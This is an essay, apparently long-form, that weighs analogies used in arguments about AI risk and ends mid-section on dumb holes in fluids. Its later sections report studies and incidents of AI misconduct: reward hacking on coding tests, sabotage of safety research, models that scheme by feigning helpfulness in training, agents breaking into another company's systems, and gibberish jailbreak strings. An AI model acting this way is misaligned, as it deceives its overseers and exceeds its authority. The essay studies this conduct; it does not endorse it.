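Even if we agreed on the figures, they would not measure maturity. A dog a fifth of the way through its life is about two and a half years old and fully grown. Species may not age the way animals do. The biologist Leigh Van Valen argued in 1973 that a species' chance of dying out hardly depends on how long it has existed. If he was right, a species that has lasted 200,000 years is no closer to old age than a new one.

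The calculation also assumes that humanity will live out a normal span, which is what is in doubt. If people die out this century, humanity is now at the end of its life. Even if all these objections hold, the future could still be far longer than the past. Ord and MacAskill need that claim, which does not depend on humanity resembling a teenager.

### Why teenagers grow up

We have less reason to expect humanity to become wiser than to expect a sixteen-year-old who drives too fast to drive more carefully at thirty, as she probably will. Her brain is still developing, roughly on an inherited schedule, and her parents can take away the car keys in the meantime. Humanity has no inherited schedule for becoming wise and no parents. We can also predict the teenager's development with some confidence because billions of people have grown up before her, but nobody has watched another humanity grow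 up.

Adults who say that adolescence passes are also a biased sample, because all of them survived it. We can correct for this with real teenagers by counting the deaths, but nobody can count the civilisations that failed. In rich countries, well over 99% of ten-year-olds live to be twenty. Ord's one-in-six risk is far higher than a teenager's risk of dying, so a reader who accepts his estimate should not be comforted by how adolescence usually turns out.

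The phrase "rite of passage" also suggests more safety than humanity has. In many such rites, adults who have been through the test themselves set it and stand by while the young attempt it. Amodei calls the passage inevitable because he thinks powerful AI is fairly simple to build, so if one company or country stops, others will carry on. That reason has nothing to do with growing up.

Comparing humanity to an adolescent can support a modest claim, that power without prudence is dangerous, or a strong one, that humanity is going through a phase that will pass. The comparison explains the modest claim well, but a reckless adult would explain it just as well. The evidence that humanity has power without prudence comes from nuclear weapons and other technologies, not from the comparison.

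The strong claim depends on something making humanity wiser over time. The fall in nuclear weapons is a hopeful sign. In his anniversary commentary, Sagan said that the world had some 50,000 of them, while MacAskill's more recent figure is 9,000 warheads. They may have counted differently, but the fall is real, and governments achieved much of it by treaty. People can therefore learn from a danger they have seen and survived. But nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it, so humanity would have to rely on near misses and warnings.

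Amodei ends his essay by saying that humanity has a way of finding the strength and wisdom it needs, "seemingly at the last minute". Häggström finds this appalling, and fears that this attitude could lead someone in Amodei's position to launch a superintelligence without everyone else's informed consent.

Ord describes an event that fits Amodei's remark but hardly supports his optimism. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, an American warship dropped depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59, which had lost radio contact with Moscow. The captain ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On any of the three other submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to fire it. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, was on board B-59, so the captain also needed his consent, and Arkhipov refused. Wisdom did prevail at the last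 minute, but only because Arkhipov was travelling on that submarine. Ord puts the chance that the crisis would have escalated to nuclear war at 10% to 50%.

### Civilisational virtues

Ord (2020), in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, suggests that we can judge humanity's character much as we judge a person's, in terms of what he calls civilisational virtues and vices. An adolescent who risks the rest of her life because she thinks only a few hours ahead is imprudent and impatient, and he says humanity is too. He compares a four-year election cycle to the next four hours of a person's life, though it comes to slightly under three hours if a million years is scaled down to 80. He thinks humanity needs more prudence, patience and wisdom to survive. He leaves open whether these virtues matter morally in themselves or are just a useful way to find weaknesses and suggest remedies.

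The idea can help us find weaknesses, but it can also point to the wrong remedy. A city can waste water even when every household is thrifty, because its mains leak. The city is wasteful, but shorter showers won't fix the pipes. Similarly, politicians who care about the next century may still neglect it if voters judge them every four years. Humanity is not a group agent, so we can correctly call it impatient without knowing where the problem lies.

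Institutions can also provide a virtue that individuals lack. Norway can save patiently even if its people are not unusually patient, because it puts its oil revenue into a fund and its governments follow a guideline to spend, on average, only the fund's expected real return.

A teenager who neglects her studies mainly harms herself, whereas a generation that gambles with the future harms other people. MacAskill's exercise, in which you imagine living every life in turn, hides this difference because every future person becomes you. In *The Weight of Forever*, a review of MacAskill's book, Wolfendale calls the exercise "only an allegory, not an argument". Because the harm falls on others, recklessness towards the future is harder to excuse than a teenager's. Caution is also harder to achieve, because self-interest gives people much less reason to protect strangers who will live in a thousand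 years than to protect their own old age.

Wolfendale also asks what growing up would mean. He says that in MacAskill's version, the teenager has to choose a career, and humanity likewise has to work out the best values and then commit to them. Wolfendale prefers Immanuel Kant's older image of enlightenment as emergence from immaturity, which means thinking for oneself and leaving later generations free to reject earlier answers. His reading of MacAskill is harsh, since MacAskill's book also warns against fixing values too early. But he is right that the comparison leaves the goal open. People disagree far more deeply about what a mature civilisation would do than parents do about what a responsible adult is like.

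### Ulysses and the mast

A compulsive gambler whose stakes rise with his winnings also has power without prudence, and we would not advise him to wait until he grows out of it. On a day when his judgement is good, he can restrain himself on worse days by signing a form that requires casinos to turn him away.

The classic example of self-binding is in Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses knows that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear it and survive, so he blocks his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. He orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. The plan works because the sailors control the rope and cannot hear the song.

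The political theorist Jon Elster made this story the model for a theory of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On his account, a person binds herself when she sets up some process in the outside world to make it more likely that she will act in a certain way later. A firm resolution alone does not count. Elster thought that societies could bind themselves too, and suggested that voters protect themselves from their own impulsiveness by holding elections only at intervals.

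He retreated from this view in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), after the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip had objected that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thought this too sweeping, but closer to the truth than the idea that politics is largely about self-binding. A majority that expects to lose the next election may write its favourite policy into the constitution so that its opponents cannot change it, and the founders of a state bind people who are not yet born. Ulysses also restrained his sailors, who never got to hear the song.

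Groups do sometimes bind themselves. In 1791, members of the French National Assembly barred themselves from sitting in the next assembly. But we have to check in each case whether a rule restrains the people who made it.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised a different objection in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Ulysses knows in advance that the song will distort his judgement. Waldron instead imagines a woman torn between religious faith and doubt. One day she settles on faith, locks up her theology books and gives a friend the key. Later she asks for it back. The friend can't refuse by claiming that she has lost her reason, because she may simply have changed her mind. Waldron believes that constitutional rights are usually like this. Citizens disagree about free speech when they adopt a constitution, and they still disagree afterwards. If a later majority wants to change the rule,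 we can't assume that its judgement is impaired.

Stephen Holmes defended constitutional limits in 1988 by arguing that they also enable a people to act. Without rules about who votes and how to count the votes, an electorate could not decide anything, just as we could not say much without grammar. This is a good defence of constitutions, but it weakens the comparison between constitutions and ropes.

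The comparison with Ulysses fits best where people agree on what they want and can identify the temptation beforehand. Most politicians want low inflation in the long run, but any government may be tempted to cut interest rates just before an election. Handing the decision to an independent central bank is quite like being tied to the mast. Waldron's objection has less force here, because a minister who wants lower rates in an election year is probably giving in to that temptation rather than acting on a better understanding of economics.

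### Promises to pause AI development

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause work on more powerful AI systems if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In Elster's terms, the pledge was closer to a resolution than to a binding constraint. It applied only to Anthropic, which also judged whether it was keeping its promise and could rewrite the policy. Anthropic might have lost some trust among customers and employees if it had broken the promise, but nobody outside the company could force it to stop.

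Waldron's objection suggests a defence of the change. Anthropic may have thought again and concluded that pausing alone would only help less careful developers. Amodei had argued along these lines a month earlier, when he called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". However, a pause pledge is mainly meant to keep a company from giving in to competitive pressure, which anyone could have foreseen in 2023. The new promise lapses when rivals are close, so if two companies are level and both follow it, neither will pause.

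Amodei's essay also proposes that democratic countries restrain others, by denying autocracies the chips needed for powerful AI. The democracies could then use the time gained to build their own systems more carefully. Elster noticed that constitutions also restrain people other than those who write them, though Amodei is open about this intention. The export controls would not make any company in a democracy spend the extra time on safety.

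Calls for shared restraint grew after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. On 9 September, according to Reuters, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which recommended placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first of these measures on its own and that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match it.

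Embedded evaluators would make it harder for a company to loosen its own rules unnoticed. But unless they can also block a launch, they are like sailors who can report that Ulysses untied himself but can't stop him. Agreeing on a common pace would bind companies more firmly than separate promises, because each could hold the others to it, provided they can check on one another. But Ulysses' sailors had wax in their ears to protect them from the Sirens, whereas every company in the race is tempted to go faster.

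A company that asks for national rules is asking the government to bind its competitors as well. Quartz describes Amodei as a billionaire "begging society to impose restraints" on a technology that his own company is racing to build. Seip would have expected this, and a large company may gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But a company that would gladly slow down if everyone else did would ask for the same rules. We can learn more by checking whether a rule would restrain the company proposing it.

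Much of the restraint is still voluntary. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a legally non-binding White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. OpenAI had already paused the training of its latest models after incidents involving its agents. According to the Associated Press, it said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, so OpenAI itself will decide when to restart.

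A law could give the rope to someone else, for example by requiring a licence that an independent regulator can withdraw. The regulator would not profit from a launch, so it would be less tempted than the companies. But it would still answer to a government, and a government that fears falling behind another country may want to untie the knots as much as any company does.

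## Human minds as evidence about AI minds

People who compare humanity to a passenger, a patient or a teenager are mostly asking what we should do about AI. To predict what an AI will do, they often ask what a person would do in its place. If a system learns that its developers will replace it next month, someone who imagines being replaced at her own job may expect the system to feel betrayed and hide files from its successor. Her prediction might come true, but it isn't obvious that her feelings are evidence for it.

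### Why we can predict other people

Nobody understands the human brain well enough to calculate what another person will do. In *Humans in Funny Suits*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that we can still predict other people's behavior by using our own brains as models. For example, a woman whose brother has just missed his flight knows that he will be short-tempered on the phone because she can imagine herself in his position, even though she doesn't know how her brain produces the prediction. Yudkowsky calls this "empathic inference".

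We can use our own minds to predict other people because human minds are built alike. Yudkowsky (2006) holds that all humans must share any complex mental machinery, and that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise. We rely on this similarity so constantly that we stop noticing it. Science fiction writers give aliens crystal bodies but still have them get angry the way humans do, and he thinks people make the same mistake about AI.

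Natural selection shows how badly the method can fail. A person managing a wood would want the foxes to have fewer cubs when rabbits were scarce. But foxes that leave more surviving cubs become more common, even if the whole population later goes hungry. According to *Humans in Funny Suits*, biologists have spent much of the time since the 1960s trying to stop one another from reasoning about evolution as if it were a person.

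Reasoning from our own minds can still work outside our species. Asterisk's *Are we smart enough to know how smart AIs are* describes how scientists came to see the old ban on discussing animals' mental states as too strict. The primatologist Frans de Waal argued that the best explanation of political manoeuvring among apes is that they can model what other apes believe and intend. Apes and humans inherited similar brains from common ancestors, and Norton thinks an analogy needs this kind of fact, one that covers both cases. So we can reason from our own minds to another mind if it shares the causes of our behaviour, or if something else reliably has the same effect.

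Some predictions that sound anthropomorphic do not depend on human psychology. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Geoffrey Hinton expects any smart AI to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. Both help with almost any goal, so a system could pursue them without fearing death, just as a chess program defends its king without being afraid. Predicting that an AI would resent being replaced does depend on human psychology, because resentment in people comes from social emotions, and the ability to plan gives a system no reason to have them.

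### The eight-year-old heir

In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra used an analogy about people to explain why it may be hard to build AI systems whose goals match ours. In it, an eight-year-old inherits a $1 trillion company from their parents and has no trusted adult to advise them. The child must hire someone to run the company, invest the money and make the decisions a parent would make, without seeing CVs or checking references.

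Some applicants are Saints, who want to look after your long-term interests. Others are Sycophants, who will do whatever pleases you now or satisfies the letter of your instructions, and still others are Schemers, who want to use your company for their own purposes.

If you asked all the applicants to explain their strategies, you would not know which strategy was good. If you chose the one whose decisions most resemble yours, the company would be run on an eight-year-old's judgement and would soon fail. If you gave several people a trial period and kept whoever made you happiest or richest, you could still end up with a Schemer, who would behave perfectly until the trial was over.

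| In the story | In AI training |
|---|---|
| The child | People training a system more capable than they are |
| The applicants | The many different models that training could produce |
| The interview or trial | Training, which finds a model that performs well |
| No way to see what applicants really want | Little understanding of a model's inner workings |
| Handing over the company | Letting the system make important decisions |

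We can vary the details one at a time, as Dennett recommends. Suppose first that the child can check references and that courts punish managers who steal. Real children inherit fortunes, which trustees manage for them. Adults who know nothing about medicine choose surgeons in much the same way, by relying on licences and other doctors. So the child is in danger because nobody as capable as the applicants is on her side, and her ignorance alone would not make the story frightening.

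AI developers may have more help than the child does. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* suggests that the child could limit what her manager is allowed to do or know. She could also have the candidates criticise one another, so that she would only need to check basic facts. This works if the candidates compete. But Cotra describes pessimists as expecting most very capable models to be Schemers, who would gain more by working together against the child.

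The child in the story sees only how people behave, and most of her difficulty would disappear if she could read their minds. Researchers in 2021 were in much the same position with their models. Progress in understanding what happens inside a model makes that part of the comparison less accurate.

The mix of applicants also matters. Suppose that 60 Saints, 30 Sycophants and 10 Schemers apply. If they all pass the interview and the child picks one at random, she has a 10% chance of hiring a Schemer. A tougher interview that exposes 15 Sycophants but only one Schemer raises that chance to almost 11%, because 9 of the remaining 84 applicants are Schemers. But if 98 of the 100 applicants were Saints, she would probably be fine with no interview. The story shows that good behaviour in a test may not reveal a good motive, but it gives no evidence about how common bad motives are.

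The applicants also arrive with ambitions formed over decades, whereas a model has no motives before training. If the child could instead raise her future manager from birth and slightly adjust his brain after every decision, her prospects would be much harder to judge. Critics of the story add that training does not choose at random among the models that would pass the test. Neural networks tend towards simple solutions, so the result depends on which motives training produces most easily. According to Cotra, optimists think a Saint is easiest to produce, while pessimists think a Schemer is, and some optimists find the comparison "too anthropomorphic" because they doubt that models will have long-term goals at all.

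Cotra also supports her argument with examples other than the heir. She describes invented objects called thneebs, which are all red and all the same shape. People usually pick out another thneeb by its shape, but neural networks usually go by colour. Training can therefore teach something the trainer did not intend. She then imagines a model that learns to design drugs. Understanding physics and chemistry nearly always helps, so the model becomes motivated by that understanding instead of by making useful drugs. Later it works out that it is in training, and it acts helpfully so that its developers will not change its motive. Researchers can test each of these steps without assuming that a model is like an ambitious job applicant.

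### Evolution or upbringing

Cotra supports the drug example by comparing training with human evolution. The argument goes like this:

1. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving many surviving offspring.
2. People came to want other things, such as friends and useful skills, because these used to help.
3. We still want them when they do nothing for reproduction, and few people try to have as many children as they can.
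4. Training selects AI systems for good performance.
5. So a trained system may want something that merely went along with good performance.

One example shows that this can happen, but to conclude that it is likely, we would need to know that training resembles evolution in whatever caused the mismatch.

The researcher Quintin Pope is among those who think human evolution is a poor guide to how AI training will turn out. Evolution changes only genes, which shape a brain's early wiring and what it finds rewarding, and the person then learns from a lifetime of experience. AI training directly adjusts the connections that produce a system's behaviour, as experience does in a child's brain. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could hardly make them care about it, whereas a language model has been trained on countless descriptions of honesty and kindness before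 its developers start to train its conduct.

The evolution story is also used as evidence for a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behaviour does not keep up. Humans became dominant quickly by evolutionary standards, so AI might do the same. Pope disagrees in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which won a $50,000 prize in 2023, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. He argues that in other species, what each generation learns is lost when it dies, and only genes carry information forward. Human knowledge began to accumulate once people could teach one another. AI developers already keep what a model learns, so he expects no similar jump. If he is right, the rise of humans is not evidence for a sudden jump in AI, though one could still happen for other reasons, for example if AI systems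 learned to design better successors.

Pope and another researcher, Alex Turner, argued in 2022 that human beings are a rich and neglected source of evidence about alignment, or getting an AI to want what people want. Genes cannot contain a list of the people someone will love, because those people have not been born yet. But most people come to love particular people, so some learning process must turn fairly crude rewards into lasting care for things in the real world. If researchers understood that process, they might be able to reproduce it.

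A common objection is that evolution gave people their capacity for empathy, and AI systems have no such history. The reply is that by the same reasoning aeroplanes could not fly, because they did not evolve either. Engineers used the principles of bird flight to build machines that can lift a ton, which no bird can do.

This is a good answer to the claim that AI cannot acquire human-like care. But engineers had to learn how wings work before they could build an aeroplane, and nobody has a comparable account of how children come to care about others. Children also start with dispositions of their own, as the baby chimpanzee did in the analogy Barnett criticised. Turner and Pope can accept both points, because they ask researchers to find out which parts of the human process matter.

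In 2023 Pope and Nora Belrose went further and argued that AI should be easier to control than people. Most parents raise decent adults with only crude tools, such as praise and punishment, while developers can change every connection in a network, choose everything it learns from, and test it thousands of times. Pope and Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%.

Critics of Belrose and Pope can reply that developers may be able to change every connection in a system without knowing which change would make it honest. Belrose and Pope can answer that training finds the changes automatically, so developers only need to judge the results. That is reasonable while developers can tell good results from bad. Once a system is capable enough to recognise a test and behave accordingly, developers are like the eight-year-old, unable to tell whether its good behaviour is genuine.

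### Hinton's mother and baby

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton proposed building "maternal instincts" into AI. He thinks attempts to keep AI submissive will fail because it will be much smarter than we are. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton called a mother controlled by her baby "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

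Hinton wants developers to aim for AI that cares for us as a mother does, but he isn't predicting that AI will love us by default. Rogelberg notes that Hinton has also compared AI to a cute tiger cub, which should worry you unless you can be very sure that it won't want to kill you when it grows up. He fears that developers will produce something like that tiger.

A baby can wake its mother at night, but she decides what it eats, where it lives and whether it is vaccinated, so "control" is a strong word for its influence over her. The example shows that a weak creature can be safe with a powerful one that cares about it, without being in charge. Babies also grow up to run their own lives, whereas people might remain in AI's care permanently. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton partly because she wants AI to preserve human dignity and agency.

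There are other cases of the less capable directing the more capable. A minister gives orders to officials who know far more than she does, and a shareholder can employ a brilliant manager. These arrangements rely on laws, salaries and the threat of dismissal, which Hinton does not expect to restrain a superintelligence. Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, quotes him as saying "You can't fire your mother". That is a reason to look for something other than dismissal. But even if motherhood were our only example of success, this would not make it likely that anyone could copy it in a machine.

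According to Zhao (2025), Hinton attributed mothers' care for their babies to evolution, hormones that reward nurturing, and a mother's inability to tolerate the sound of her baby crying. In Boran's summary, the philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human care is tied to chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack, so a machine could at best simulate it.

Thagard's objection is strong against anyone who expects care to appear once AI is intelligent enough. It is weaker against Hinton, who wants people to build care into AI deliberately. A system that reliably protected people would keep them safe whether or not it felt anything. Boran puts the difficulty better when she says simulated care guarantees nothing if incentives change. Other critics in Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agree with Thagard but think the missing biochemistry is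 only part of the problem, since simulated emotion is strategic.

"Maternal instinct" is also not always automatic. Many women do not bond with their babies immediately, and research finds that the bond often develops through learning, according to Futurism's *Mommy Issues*. But this could help Hinton's case, because a machine might be able to learn something that does not depend on an automatic instinct. Boran also finds the metaphor sexist, since it treats self-sacrifice as natural for women. Hinton could avoid that objection by talking about devoted parents, without changing his argument.

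Hinton also thinks that most AI mothers would not want to remove their maternal instinct, because they would not want us to die. A loving mother would refuse a pill that stopped her caring about her child, but the same reasoning applies to any strong motive, including the imaginary drug-designing model's fascination with physics. So Hinton has a reason to expect care to last if developers can produce it, but he admits that he has no method of producing it. His claim about most AI mothers is also not very reassuring if one uncaring system could kill everyone.

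Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tried the proposal on a small scale with the roles reversed, so that the AI starts as a child. A "mother" network taught a "child" network in a simulated world where people get thirsty, water may be poisoned, and the child can earn rewards by working on its own task instead of helping. The trained networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. Much of this result comes from the design, which includes a fixed definition of harm and a veto on harmful actions that no reward can override. Hinton's argument depends on the AI choosing to keep such safeguards, and Balogh has no general result on whether the child would.

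### Experiments on character in language models

Unlike Yudkowsky's aliens, language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which may make them resemble people. To predict how a story or an argument continues, a model has to learn how different kinds of people behave. If it also uses what it learned when it answers questions, ideas about human character might help us predict its behaviour.

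In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without mentioning the flaws. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave answers hostile to human interests about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. They called this effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not arise when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational.

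The educational examples are the most useful comparison because they contain insecure code but no deception. We would judge a person similarly: a colleague who secretly puts flaws in your software probably can't be trusted with other things, but there is nothing wrong with writing flawed software for a security class.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, turn this into a general account in *The Persona Selection Model*. On their view, a model first learns from text to simulate a huge range of characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which users talk to. Each training example is then evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. The account also explains why a model that had learned to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth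 century.

Anthropic had tested a similar idea in November 2025. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit before the tests could fail. They then trained it on real coding tasks where the cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

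In another version, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It cheated just as readily, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Marks and colleagues compare this method, called inoculation prompting, to praising a child for playing a bully in the school play rather than for actual bullying. She learns different things about herself in the two cases, even though the actions are similar.

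This is impressive support for the idea that a model's self-image matters, because the researchers changed only what the cheating implied, not the cheating itself. But *Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a rival explanation. It argues that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training, so the behaviour that safety training had suppressed comes back. Betley's comparison with secure code shows that not all further training does this, but it doesn't refute the rival explanation, since training on secretly flawed code may undo safety training more directly than training on good code does. Both explanations may be partly right.

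Looking inside the models helps to tell these explanations apart. Marks and colleagues describe a study by Wang and colleagues, who found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that became stronger in the misaligned versions. Bad behaviour increased when the researchers strengthened the pattern by hand and decreased when they weakened it. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Lu and colleagues found another pattern that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. When researchers stopped two models from drifting too far from it, harmful responses fell from 83% to 41% in one and from 65% to 33% in the other, according to *Large language models can drift from helpful personas to harmful ones*. These results are stronger evidence than behaviour alone because the researchers manipulated the supposed cause. Still, about half of the harmful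 responses remained in the second study, and researchers may find it easier to recognise familiar characters than anything new that a model has learned.

Some of the characters that language models imitate are AIs. When researchers started an answer for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, a standard example in stories about AI takeover. Tice and colleagues found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to a model's training text made the finished assistant behave worse, and that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. So anyone predicting a language model's behavior should consider what its training text would lead a reader to expect of an AI, as well as what a person would do.

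Models make some mistakes that do not seem like those of any plausible character. Models with advanced mathematical ability have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and some strings of near-gibberish can make a model comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is still trying to portray the Assistant but doing it badly, like an author who cannot write a character cleverer than herself. That may be true, but a theory can explain away almost any failure in this way. Their explanation would be more convincing if it predicted where the portrayal would fail.

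### Systems that are less like people

Understanding the Assistant character might not be enough to understand the whole system. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities, including that the model is like an alien with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask, and that it has no goals and merely runs the character as a computer runs a program. They are unsure which is closer to the truth.

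One of their experiments shows why it is hard to tell. They wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one it strongly dislikes, and had the model continue the message. The model wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. In a larger set of such tests, an earlier version without the assistant training gave the two results roughly even odds. The Assistant's preferences had affected words that were supposed to be the user's. An alien behind the mask could explain this, but so could a program that had confused the user's character with the Assistant's.

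Other kinds of training may make AI systems less humanlike. AI systems have learned to play Go better than any person through trial and error, without studying human games. Developers now also give language models a great deal of trial-and-error training after they learn from text. In an online discussion of *The persona selection model*, a commenter asked whether its account would still hold once that training outweighs the learning from text. Marks and colleagues did not notice the account becoming less accurate during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they think it could later. They mention that systems might do work for which human behaviour offers little guidance, such as running hundreds of factories at once or working directly with genetic data.

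There is also no text by or about a real superintelligence. A model trained on human writing can learn what people imagine one would do, but those people have no experience of one.

Even a system with a thoroughly human character could be hard to predict, because its situation would be unlike a human's. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the social norms and institutions that constrain people do not constrain AI systems. A bank clerk who has been honest for twenty years will probably be honest tomorrow, but we know much less about what she would do if she could make a million copies of herself and nobody could dismiss her.

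## How much an analogy should change a probability

A woman thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. She then hears about a chimpanzee that grew up in a loving home and later attacked its owner. The story disturbs her, but it isn't obvious whether she should raise her estimate to 6% or 20%, or leave it at 5%. Bayes's rule, a theorem about how evidence changes probabilities, lets her work this out if she can estimate how likely the evidence would be if AI were going to cause a catastrophe, and how likely it would be if AI weren't.

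### Bayes's rule in odds

The rule is simplest with odds. A probability of 5% means 5 chances in favour and 95 against, or odds of 1 to 19. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The left side is the odds of the claim after the evidence, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

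Suppose a medical test is positive for 90% of people who have a disease and 9% of people who don't. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10, so a patient who had a 5% chance of being ill now has odds of 10:19, or a probability of about 34%. Few analogies are as informative as that. If the chimpanzee story has a ratio of 1.5, the woman's odds rise from 1:19 to 1.5:19, and her estimate goes from 5% to about 7%. Nobody has measured the ratio for this story, so 1.5 is only an illustration, but it shows why a doubtful person should remain doubtful after hearing one fairly good analogy.

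The chimpanzee's attack on its owner doesn't depend on what AI turns out to do, so it can be evidence about AI only through a more general claim. If strong dispositions usually override the effects of kind treatment, in any sort of mind, we should expect more attacks by hand-reared animals and more trouble from AI. The attack makes that general claim a little more probable, which makes trouble from AI more probable. If nothing general connects the two, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

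She has probably also known for years that chimpanzees are dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a difficulty for treating analogies as evidence: her 5% should already reflect everything she knew, so the story gives her nothing new to apply the rule to. If she followed some other rule that raised her estimate without new evidence, she could accept a set of bets that was certain to lose her money.

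Some philosophers answer that we use analogies earlier, to show that a new hypothesis deserves a starting probability high enough for later evidence to matter. Others allow people to revise their starting probabilities when an argument makes them notice something, though there are no rules for how much. The second answer seems realistic, because hardly anyone has worked out everything that follows from what they know. The woman may never have connected chimpanzees with AI, in which case we can read the ratio of 1.5 as the weight she would have given the comparison if she had thought of it before.

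### Ten analogies that rest on one similarity

Suppose that instead of the chimpanzee comparison, she hears ten comparisons from a more practised speaker. She hears, for example, that gorillas now depend on human goodwill, that the first people in New Zealand hunted the moa (a giant flightless bird) to extinction, and that European colonists took land from peoples with weaker weapons. If each comparison has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and we multiply them, the combined ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The odds become 58 to 19, and her estimate rises from 5% to about 75%.

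Multiplying the ratios overstates the evidence here. No single comparison was very convincing, and multiplying is correct only if each one gives separate support. These all rest on the same similarity, that a more capable group met a less capable one. If AI lacks whatever made the colonists dangerous, it probably also lacks what made the moa hunters dangerous, so both comparisons would fail.

To model the difference this makes, let X be the claim that more capable beings of any kind usually displace less capable ones. The woman gives X a 50% chance. She thinks the chance of catastrophe is 9% if X is true and 1% if it is false, which averages to 5%. Each example is four times as probable if X is true as if it is false.

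| Number of analogies | If each gives separate support | If all support only X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 8.5% |
| 3 | 15.1% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 75.2% | 9.0% |

The first analogy has almost the same effect in both columns. After that, the second column hardly changes, because the examples can only convince her of X, and even if she were certain of X, she would put the risk at 9%. To go above that, she needs evidence about something else, such as whether AI systems will have aims of their own. The comparison between AI training and human evolution is about how motives form, so it could add evidence that an eleventh story of conquest would not. One quick check for dependence is whether a single objection would defeat several comparisons at once.

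### Comparisons chosen to fit

A single analogy can also be much weaker evidence than it seems if the speaker went looking for it. Suppose that under one theory, 80% of the species that people rear by hand eventually attack their keepers, and under another, only 20% do. If we pick one of these species at random and it attacks, the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, in favour of the first theory.

Now suppose that a speaker looks through twenty species and tells us about one that attacks. If the first theory is true, she is practically certain to find one. If the second is true, her chance of finding one is 1 − 0.8²⁰, which is about 99%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.01, so her story, even if true, should barely change how probable we think each theory is.

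History and nature contain so many cases that someone arguing for a claim about AI can nearly always find an apt comparison, whether or not the claim is true, so finding one is almost no evidence for it. We would learn more if she had looked hard and found nothing, since that would be surprising if her claim were true.

One way to check for selection is to look just as hard for an analogy on the other side, as Barnett did when he countered the chimpanzee analogy with one about a golden retriever. If the retriever analogy is as good as the chimpanzee one, its ratio is 1/1.5, the two ratios cancel, and the woman's probability returns to 5%, not to the 50% that people sometimes infer when two analogies conflict.

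If nobody can find a good comparison on the other side, the original one deserves more weight. For example, if many people had searched without success for alternatives to Hinton's example of a baby controlling its mother, their failure would be better evidence than the example itself that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones. But a critic can always dismiss each proposed alternative, such as a minister who directs expert officials. So both sides should agree on what counts as a good comparison before they start looking.

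### Black holes in the laboratory

Physicists have a similar problem with black holes, which they can't experiment on. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes give off faint radiation, but it is far too weak to detect against the background radiation of space. In 1981 William Unruh suggested studying fluids instead. If water drains from a bath faster than sound travels through it, sound from below the drain can't get out, just as light can't get out of a black hole. Physicists call this a "dumb hole" because it is silent. The equations for sound near a dumb hole have the same form as those for light near a black hole, so a dumb hole should give off a faint hiss that corresponds to Hawking's radiation.

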